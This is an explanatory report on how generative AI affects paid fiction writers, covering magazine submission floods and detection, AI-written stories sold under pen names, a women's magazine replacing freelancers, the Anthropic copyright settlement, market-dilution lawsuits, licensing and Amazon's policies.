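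Many of the newer magazines publish online. Clarkesworld, a leading science fiction magazine, is free to read online and publishes six to eight original stories a month, according to Duotrope's *Clarkesworld*. It pays 14 cents a word, according to The Grinder, a database of fiction markets. By Reynolds's estimate, a penny in 1932 was worth 23 cents in 2024, so Clarkesworld pays about three-fifths of the ordinary pulp rate of a penny a word. Some magazines outside science fiction pay more. *Gray's Sporting Journal* offers $600 for a story of up to 1,500 words, or at least 40 cents a word.

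The bigger change since the 1930s is that magazines buy fewer stories. Clarkesworld pays $700 for a 5,000-word story. A writer would have to sell 72 of these a year to earn $50,000, and Clarkesworld publishes only about 84 stories a year. Apex Magazine, which appears six times a year, published 119,236 words of original fiction in 2024, not enough to fill two issues of a pulp. It raised $22,919 from 521 supporters to help pay for the following year.

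The odds of selling a story are also much worse. In 1935 Frank Gruber sold 55 of his 57 stories. Clarkesworld received 14,805 submissions in 2025, according to *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats* (2026) by Clarke, the magazine's founder and editor. It had about 84 places, enough for roughly one in 176 submissions. If every submission had the same chance, authors would earn an average of about four dollars for each one.

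### Older troubles

Reynolds blames the decline on readers who got used to free stories online, the loss of advertising and the difficulty of distributing printed magazines. Clarke's newsstand figures support the last point. The genre magazines he tracked sold only 25 to 50 percent of the copies they shipped. Shops destroy the rest, and the publisher bears the loss. Pulp publishers in the 1930s could make money while selling half their print run, but Clarke considers newsstand distribution the quickest way for a magazine to go bankrupt.

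Selling online brought its own problems. Clarke told Liptak for *How Clarkesworld Magazine has endured for two decades* (2026) that he and his colleagues started Clarkesworld in 2006 partly to see whether an online fiction magazine could have a workable business model. Amazon later became an important source of subscribers, but in December 2022 it announced that it would stop selling magazine subscriptions. It offered Clarkesworld a place in Kindle Unlimited instead, for less money. Clarke called the news "devastating", according to Wikipedia's *Clarkesworld Magazine*.

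There is no good evidence that these magazines have lost many readers to AI. Amazon caused losses that are easy to blame on AI because its announcement came a few weeks after ChatGPT's release.

### The flood at Clarkesworld

AI first caused trouble for these magazines through machine-written submissions. Clarkesworld used to catch about ten plagiarized stories in a typical month. In January 2023 it banned about 100 people for sending plagiarized or machine-written stories. According to Good e-Reader, by 20 February it had received 500 machine-written stories and 700 by humans that month. The magazine then stopped taking submissions.

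Most of the people sending these stories weren't aspiring writers. Fortune (2023) reported that Clarke traced many of them to websites and videos promoting magazine writing as a "side hustle". Magazines that paid well and were always open to submissions received the most. The stories were easy to reject. Sheila Williams, the editor of *Asimov's*, became suspicious when three people sent her stories called "The Last Hope" within a few weeks, according to The Verge's *AI-generated fiction is flooding literary magazines* (2023).

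Bad stories take time to read. If a magazine's reader spends five minutes on each submission, 700 stories written by people take about 58 hours. Another 500 machine-written stories, each of which the sender can generate in less time than it takes to reject, add about 42 hours of work and probably include none worth buying.

Clarkesworld reopened in March 2023 with software, written by Clarke, that checks each submission and moves suspicious ones into a separate queue so that his volunteers can read the rest. Clarke reads every suspicious story himself and bans the author only if he is certain. If he is 99 percent sure, he rejects the story and flags the author for closer attention next time. He keeps how the software works secret to avoid helping people get around it.

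By 2025 this system had handled floods "significantly worse" than the one that closed the magazine to submissions, and Clarke had banned thousands of people. But it protects the volunteers by giving him a substantial amount of extra work.

The AI submissions have also changed. The early ones were entirely machine-written and came mostly from outside the United States. Clarke now sees more stories that he thinks people wrote partly with AI, and the United States has become the main source. The 2025 total of 14,805 submissions excludes stories that led to bans but includes those he only suspected of AI use. Total submissions and suspected stories each rose by about 130 a month that year, so suspected AI use accounted for practically all the growth.

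### Who loses a chance to sell

Other magazines limit when writers can submit. *The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction* temporarily closed online submissions a few months after *Clarkesworld* did, and other closures followed, according to Wildhouse Publishing (2026), a small press. Some editors turned to writers they already knew. *Uncanny Magazine* received 2,800 stories in one two-week window and said AI was a big reason.

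Strange Horizons opened to submissions three times in 2025 and closed each time it reached a limit, which was 1,000 stories for general submissions. If 200 of the first 1,000 stories are machine-written, 200 human writers will miss the chance to submit, even if the editors reject every machine-written story. The magazine still buys as many stories as it otherwise would, so writers as a group earn the same.

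AI isn't the only reason for these limits. Reynolds attributes short submission windows to profits too small to pay staff, and magazines used them before ChatGPT. Competition was also already severe. Steffen reports in *Diabolical Plots Lineup Announcement! (from July 2025 Window)* that his magazine accepted 25 of 1,797 submissions and disqualified only seven.

Clarkesworld accepted slightly more stories in 2025 than in 2024, so AI did not reduce the number of sales there. But in 2023 its editor, Neil Clarke, had warned that the flood of AI-generated submissions would raise barriers for new and international authors, and it did for those writing in languages other than English. Clarke had been experimenting with short submission periods for their stories, with very good results, but he had to put them on hold because of the time he spent dealing with AI.

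Pulp editors also preferred authors they knew, but Gruber estimated that they still bought about a tenth of their stories from amateurs. Today's magazines are so small that a few dozen reliable writers could fill a year's issues, and AI gives editors a good reason to buy only from them.

### Rules against AI

Most of the leading science fiction magazines ban AI completely. *Clarkesworld* refuses any story written, developed or translated with it, and contributors must confirm in their contracts that they didn't use it. *Better Without AI* (Klimek, 2026) quotes guidelines from *Asimov's* that also prohibit using ChatGPT to come up with plots, characters or settings. Editors have practically no way to enforce that last rule, since a chatbot's plot leaves no trace once a person has written the story.

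In December 2025, the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association announced that work written partly with AI could compete for its Nebula Awards if authors disclosed the AI use. Writers protested, and within days the association apologized and made such work ineligible.

These rules did not keep AI stories out. In July 2026, editors compared notes and concluded that one author had used AI and several pen names to sell stories to multiple magazines. Solarpunk Magazine found that it had published two of the stories in the same issue under different names. Translunar Travelers Lounge (2026) removed a story and barred the author, who had also broken its rules by submitting several times in one submission period. Apex Book Company's *AI Statement* announced that Apex Magazine was also withdrawing a story.

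Each such sale takes a fee and a place in the magazine from a human writer without the editor knowing. The known cases involve only a handful of stories and little money, but editors can count only the AI stories they have caught. Uncanny's editors described the AI submissions in their pile as "complete trash", which may be true of the ones they recognized. The AI detector Pangram missed nearly all the passages by fine-tuned models in the study of stylistic imitation, and editors could easily miss some too.

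Editors of themed magazines and anthologies may be especially easy to fool. Short Story Rex (2026), a newsletter about short fiction, points out that an editor who describes exactly the kind of story she wants has more or less written a prompt. It also criticizes Bona Books, a small press that accepted a suspected AI story, for overlooking obvious weaknesses in the draft because it liked the premise.

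AI's effect on editors is clearer than its effect on writers' incomes. Lesley Conner, who edits Apex Magazine, writes in the magazine's *Reality, Exhaustion, and AI* that one AI story took up her whole team's attention. For the first time in 15 years as an editor, she wondered whether the job was worth doing. Many submission readers are volunteers, and a small magazine may not survive if they quit.

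### Wrongly suspected writers

Clarke's software sometimes flags human work. When he finds a mistake, he returns the story to the main pile, and he has bought and published some of these stories. The mistake delays his reply by a few hours to a couple of weeks, but he never publicly accuses the author.

Writers whose stories are already in print face a greater risk. The Martello Journal apologized in *We Got Hosed* (December 2026) for publishing a piece that two detectors had rated as certainly AI-generated. The contributor denied it and suggested that a grammar checker might have misled the detectors, but had no notes or drafts to show. The editors were fairly sure the piece was AI-generated but did not name the contributor. They left it up, partly because their guidelines hadn't banned AI. Landymore's *Top Literary Magazine Offers Bizarre Response to Accusations* describes accusations over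 a prize-winning story published by *Granta*, a much more prominent literary magazine.

For more than a month in the spring of 2025, Google's AI-written search summaries included the false claim that the magazine Clarkesworld published AI-generated stories.

Apex has decided not to use detectors or ask authors for early drafts. This spares honest writers some indignity, but the magazine must rely on its readers' judgment, which has already failed once. Clarke had good reasons to avoid commercial detectors in 2023, when they were expensive and "prone to false negatives and positives", but they have improved since then. At Pangram's reported error rate of 4 in 10,000, a magazine that checked 14,805 human-written stories a year would wrongly flag about six. If an editor reread the flagged stories herself, as Clarke does, using a detector would probably do less harm than closing submissions to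 writers the magazine doesn't know, though a detector's result would be a poor basis for accusing anyone in public.

### A magazine that stopped buying stories

At least one paying magazine has begun replacing its writers with AI. Take a Break Fiction Feast is Bauer Media's British monthly of short stories for women. Alice Brooker reports in Press Gazette, a trade publication, that on 12 June its regular writers received an email pausing commissions because the magazine had received too many, with no mention of AI. A second email, on 1 July, indicated that the magazine would rely on in-house stories made with "AI tools". Pangram rated the stories credited to the in-house team as entirely AI-generated.

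This is a clear case of writer replacement. The magazine still costs £3.50 in shops and still prints short stories, but it no longer pays freelancers for them. Bauer has called the change a pause, so it may buy stories again, but it will have little financial reason to if sales hold up. The loss is serious for short-story writers because women's magazines were one of the few markets that accepted pulp writers after the pulps closed.

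Science fiction magazines are unlikely to replace their writers with AI soon. Their editors mostly despise AI fiction, and they depend on a few hundred or a few thousand supporters, many of whom are writers themselves. Apex, for example, would risk losing its 521 backers to save a modest sum on stories. Commercial magazines that sell a familiar title more than particular writers have the most to gain from using AI instead. Someone who picks up Fiction Feast for its stories and puzzles has probably never heard of the authors.

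## What new work or legal claims could make up for lost income?

No new medium is hiring fiction writers today on the scale that comics and paperbacks did after the war. AI has created some work, such as correcting machine-written text, but this work pays less than the writing it replaces and requires far fewer people. Today's authors have legal claims that the pulp writers lacked. One settlement is now paying about $3,000 a book, which is a lot for an occasional novelist but covers only a few months of lost income for many full-time ones.

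### Correcting and training AI

Clients who generate their own text often still need a person to fix it. In *From Producing to Validating*, freelancers report that clients draft with AI, complain that the result sounds machine-made, and hire someone to repair it for less than they once paid for original work. The paper gives no pay figures. Translators went through the same change earlier, when agencies began sending them machine translations to revise at lower rates, even though correcting a fluent text with hidden mistakes can take more care than translating from scratch.

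Coral Hart's 200 romances suggest that editing AI-written fiction may provide little work. A proofreader who reads 3,000 words an hour would finish all eight million words in about 2,700 hours, or sixteen months of full-time work, while one ghostwriter would have needed about 27 years to write them. Hart's proofreader also does some rewriting, so the actual difference is smaller than twenty to one. But Hart already uses AI to repair plots and catch mistakes, which reduces the editing left for people.

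AI companies also pay people to write sample texts and rate the models' answers. DataAnnotation, which recruits for this work, has advertised pay starting at about $20 an hour. Forty hours a week at that rate would be $41,600 a year, but contractors have no guarantee of steady work, and nobody seems to have counted the fiction writers who do it. The work is also insecure because good ratings help build models that need less rating. The fine-tuned models that beat trained writers at imitation learned from published novels, so nobody had to commission new fiction to improve them.

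### Subscriptions, serials and games

Some fiction writers sell directly to readers through subscription services such as Patreon. Fantasy writers on the serial site Royal Road, for example, often post chapters free and charge subscribers to read ahead. A writer with 1,000 subscribers at $5 a month takes in $60,000 a year before fees.

Few writers can find that many. *Apex Magazine*, which has an established name and dozens of contributors, raised an average of $44 each from its 521 supporters. At that rate, a single writer would need more than 1,100 supporters to raise $50,000. Brandon Sanderson raised $41.7 million on Kickstarter in 2022, but he was already a bestselling fantasy novelist. Amazon tried to build a bigger market for serials with Kindle Vella, then closed it in February 2025.

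Established serial writers face less of a threat from AI than most writers do, because their subscribers are paying a particular person. But newcomers have to find their first subscribers on sites where other people can post machine-written chapters every day.

Games are the closest modern equivalent of the comics that hired Edmond Hamilton, because they are a popular medium that buys stories. But many games need few writers or none, and studios have been cutting staff. In the Game Developers Conference's 2025 survey, 19 percent of people in narrative jobs had been laid off in the past year, compared with 11 percent of all developers. The end of the pandemic boom probably explains most of those cuts. Language models could still keep the jobs from coming back, particularly the junior ones, because the models can write minor characters' dialogue cheaply.

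### Publishing more books with AI

The clearest financial gains have gone to writers who use AI to publish more. Of the 385 pen names that kept releasing AI books in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, 287 raised their monthly output. The 15 top-earning AI books each brought in more than $220,000 before Amazon's share. At Amazon's 70 percent royalty rate, which applies to most e-books priced from $2.99 to $9.99, a writer would keep at least $154,000 from such a book. But only about one in 190 of the sample's roughly 2,900 AI books earned that much.

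Hart's romances earned perhaps $500 each in 2025. At that rate, a writer needs 100 books a year to make $50,000. One writer can manage that with AI, but if 10,000 did, they would add a million novels a year. Unless readers spent far more on fiction, earnings per book would soon fall, so using AI protects a writer's income best while most of her competitors don't use it.

### Could cheaper production create more writing work?

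The best argument for optimism is that cheaper production has created work for writers before. Munsey's use of cheap paper made the pulps possible, and the pulps came to support more than a thousand writers. AI could also create work for writers by cutting the other costs of publishing fiction.

Generative AI could create work for writers by making thousands of stories profitable that were never worth producing before. A narrator who charges $250 per finished hour would cost $2,250 for a nine-hour audiobook, so a novelist who would earn only $1,500 from the recording would lose money. With a synthetic voice, which Amazon already offers to some self-published authors, she could produce it for almost nothing and keep the $1,500. The same could happen with comics, small games and translations.

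The argument holds only if a person still writes the story when AI does the expensive part. Munsey needed writers however cheap his paper was, but a producer using AI may be able to get the story from it too. A company that uses AI to draw a thousand comics would then have little reason to hire a thousand writers for them. The evidence so far also weighs against the argument. When AI images made the stock picture marketplace grow, sales of human-made pictures fell, and Upwork clients were still posting fewer writing jobs in 2026.

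Cheaper production will probably create some new income for writers, but most of it will likely go to those who already own stories. A novelist with thirty older books can turn them all into audiobooks, while a beginner has nothing to convert. Audiobook narrators lose work regardless of which writers benefit.

### The Anthropic settlement

The thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two nonfiction authors sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2024. Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from two pirate libraries. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on lawfully acquired books was fair use, which doesn't require the author's permission, but that the piracy was not fair use. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion rather than face a trial over the piracy. Another judge gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026, as AP (2026) reported.

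According to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, a book qualifies only if Anthropic downloaded it and its copyright was registered with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication. The registration must also have come before the download or within three months of publication. Only 482,460 books met these conditions.

Authors and publishers claimed 91 percent of the books covered by the Anthropic settlement. The fund was fixed, so the large number of claims reduced the payment for each book. In March 2026, when only 55 percent had been claimed, each book stood to receive about $4,876, according to the Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement Update*.

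The first payments from Anthropic's copyright settlement, $2,203.56 a book, were due in the week of 23 November 2026. *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they have begun to arrive. Each payment is about 70 percent of the award for a book, which implies a total of roughly $3,150. The rest depends on Anthropic's last deposit, due within 30 days of its stock market listing on 19 November. Claimants who still disagree about how to divide the money must wait for a later round, according to the official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement.

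A self-published author who owns her book outright keeps the whole award, while an author with a publisher usually gets half. *Anthropic Settlement Update* (Strauss, 2026) reports that this split angered many writers when Strauss posted that Bloomsbury would receive $21 million for 14,087 titles. Publishers have a legal basis for their half because they own the publication rights, but some have given up money. Wizards of the Coast told The Seattle Times that it would pass on its share, about $1.2 million for some 400 Dungeons & Dragons books, to the books' writers.

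The table compares the award with the 11 to 20 percent of sales that self-published novelists may be losing to AI books. The examples use a full-time income of $50,000 and the $1,500 median income from the 2024 survey of fiction writers.

| Author | Award before tax | Possible loss per year | Time covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median earner, one book, half to a publisher | $1,575 | $165 to $300 | 5 to 10 years |
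| Full-time, one self-published book | $3,150 | $5,500 to $10,000 | 4 to 7 months |
| Full-time, ten self-published books | $31,500 | $5,500 to $10,000 | 3 to 6 years |
| Full-time, no registered books | nothing | $5,500 to $10,000 | none |

A single award of $3,150 would replace little of a permanent loss of income. Invested at 4 percent, it would yield $126 a year. To replace $5,500 a year at the same return, a novelist would need $137,500, the award for about 44 books.

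The settlement pays for piracy rather than for sales lost to AI, and it also misses many of the writers who face competition from AI. Anthropic finished downloading in the summer of 2022, so nobody who has started writing since then can have an eligible book. Self-published authors, who face the most AI competition, are often ineligible because they have not registered their copyrights. Under Alsup's ruling, a company that buys one copy of each book before training on it would owe nothing.

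### Market dilution in court

A second legal argument deals directly with lost sales. American judges decide fair use by weighing four factors: the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much of it the copier took, and the effect on the market for the original. Judges traditionally applied the last factor mostly to substitutes for a particular work, such as a pirated edition that people buy instead of the authorized one.

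Under the market dilution theory, the harm includes competition from new works that don't copy anyone's writing. Suppose a company trains a model on a novelist's thrillers and its customers publish 4,000 thrillers with it. None of them repeats a sentence of hers, so she can't sue over those books. She can argue instead that the company needed permission to copy her novels for training, because the new thrillers have cut her sales.

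The US Copyright Office endorsed this argument in May 2025, in the pre-publication version of a report on AI training. It gave the example that if people publish thousands of AI-generated romance novels, readers will probably buy fewer of the human-written ones used in training. The Office admitted that the argument was legally new, and judges don't have to follow its advice.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case brought by thirteen authors, Judge Vince Chhabria adopted the theory in June 2025 but ruled for Meta because the authors had offered no real evidence of dilution. Bloomberg Industry Group's *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (2026) quotes him as writing that it "can't be right" to excuse the copying just because the millions of competing works don't infringe. He thought AI books would hardly hurt sales of Agatha Christie but could stop the next Agatha Christie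 from being noticed. The Authors Guild (2025) called the ruling a win for Meta on technical grounds, but that understates the weakness of the authors' case, since harm to the market was the most important thing they had to prove.

Alsup had rejected the same theory that week. According to Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs*, he compared it to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce an explosion of competing works. The comparison leaves out how much faster a model can write than a class of children, but it raises a fair question about how much competition is too much. Mass Law Blog predicts that judges would have to settle disputes between experts over how many AI books count as substitutes, how similar they must be and over what period.

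Other critics worry about where the theory would lead. *Market Dilution or Market Delusion* (R Street Institute, 2026) argues that competition is not infringement. Authors Alliance, a group that favours broad fair use, warns in its brief that a legal rule "does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it" (quoted in Kang, *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2026). Paperbacks, for example, cut into the pulps' sales without breaking any law, and few people would want the courts to have stopped that. The writers' best answer is that paperback publishers did not copy the pulps in order to compete with them.

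Chakrabarty and colleagues, including Jane Ginsburg, a professor at Columbia Law School, have since produced much of the evidence that Chhabria found missing. A defendant could still object that their study doesn't identify which company's model wrote each book, or show that the books' sales depended on training with copyrighted novels. If a model trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright books could write romances that sold just as well, human novelists would lose the same sales without any unauthorized copying. The imitation experiments support the novelists' case on this point, because readers liked the AI passages much more after the models had trained on particular authors' books.

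No appeals court has ruled on dilution by generative AI. At the end of September 2026, a federal appeals court ruled against Ross Intelligence, a startup that had trained a legal search tool on summaries from the Westlaw database. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the decision as the first American appeals ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. But Ross had built a direct rival to Westlaw, so the decision is a weak guide to cases about novels. The judges also stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

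A case in Manhattan matters more to novelists. It combines lawsuits against OpenAI by the Authors Guild, *The New York Times* and others. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the parties asked Judge Sidney Stein in September 2026 to decide fair use without a trial, and that he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups on 6 November. OpenAI cites 20 briefs in its favour, including one from the US government, and several attack the dilution theory, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

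Music publishers are pursuing a similar case against Anthropic over song lyrics. The judge first seemed open to fair use (Law360, *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*), then called the company's arguments "slippery" at a later hearing (Law360, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). The outcome in both cases is hard to predict.

### What a licence could pay

If the authors win, AI companies will probably have to buy licences. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, told Stein that a robust market for these licences already exists. The best-known book deal suggests what a licence might pay. In late 2024 HarperCollins offered authors $2,500 a title, half of a $5,000 fee, to license some older nonfiction for three years of AI training.

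That comes to $833 a year. A novelist with ten books on the same terms would receive $8,330, about as much as a full-time self-published novelist may be losing. Several AI companies might each want a licence, which would raise the total. Regular licence fees, like the fee the musicians' fund collected on every new record, could therefore help working novelists far more than the Anthropic settlement.

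Novelists might not get such terms, however. An AI company doesn't need every published romance to train a model to write one. It could license 10,000 and ignore the rest, and authors who refused would still face competition from the model. A court victory would give authors training rights to sell, but it wouldn't stop AI-generated books from diluting the market for theirs.

### Amazon and the lesson of 1957

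Amazon could help self-published novelists without waiting for a court. Its limit of ten new books a week restricts almost nobody. A limit of two a month would have allowed Hart twice as many books as she published before AI, but cut her 2025 output by almost 90%. Amazon would have to make exceptions for authors reissuing old books and watch for people opening extra accounts.

Amazon's disclosure rule is also weak. Amazon doesn't show customers what authors declare, and the rule exempts text that authors wrote themselves and revised with AI. One reviewer of Bill Johns's ChatGPT-written books, quoted by Krass, complained that Amazon sold them "without at least informing its customers". But a visible label would probably help honest authors only a little, because labels had a slight effect on readers in the experiments.

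Amazon has the most direct control over authors' income through Kindle Unlimited. The programme typically pays less than half a cent a page, and authors can't sell an enrolled e-book in any other shop. Amazon could reserve part of the fund that pays authors for human-written books, or add money to it as AI books take up more of the reading. It has little reason to do either, because it earns its share whoever wrote the book. That would change if disappointed readers cancelled their subscriptions.

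When American News stopped distributing magazines in 1957, writers risked losing access to readers. Writers can now publish for free, and so many people do that readers struggle to find any one book. Self-publishers registered more than 3.5 million titles in the United States in 2025, 39 percent more than the year before, according to figures that Chakrabarty and colleagues cite.

Authors increasingly have to pay to reach readers. Suppose a novelist earns $3.49 on a $4.99 e-book and advertises it on Amazon at 30 cents a click. If one click in ten leads to a sale, she spends $3 to earn $3.49. If competition raises the price to 40 cents a click, she loses 51 cents on every copy sold through the ads and can't afford to keep advertising.

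Losing a distributor is also still a danger. Amazon's decision to stop selling magazine subscriptions hurt *Clarkesworld* much as a distributor's refusal hurt the last pulps. A novelist whose books are all in Kindle Unlimited would lose nearly all her book income if Amazon closed her account.

### What publishers do with AI, and what contracts say

Authors with traditional publishers depend less on Amazon's rules, but their publishers are using AI too. Bestselling authors complained anonymously to *Wired* about this in October 2026, according to The A.V. Club's *Read This*. One found that the marketing copy for a novel contained invented quotations from it. Others suspected that AI was responsible for revisions that made no sense. Macmillan introduced an office chatbot called NOA in 2024 and later replaced it with Google's Gemini. The company says it has not told staff to use Gemini for any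 part of the publishing process.

These tools don't replace novelists, but they could take work from freelancers who write jacket copy or edit manuscripts, which some novelists do between books. They also weaken the case for having a publisher. One author asked *Wired* why writers couldn't use the tools themselves and skip the publisher. Writers could, but they would give up the advance and access to bookshops, which are still their best protection against dilution.

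Contracts are only starting to deal with AI. Since 2023 the Authors Guild has recommended a clause that forbids publishers from licensing a book for AI training without the author's consent. Penguin Random House began printing a notice against AI training in its books in 2024, but a notice can't override fair use if courts decide training qualifies.

An older clause in many contracts, which requires the publisher to register the book's copyright, has been worth more so far. Authors whose publishers forgot to register got nothing from the Anthropic settlement, but the Authors Guild says they may be able to sue for breach of contract. Macmillan has offered to pay its authors what they missed.
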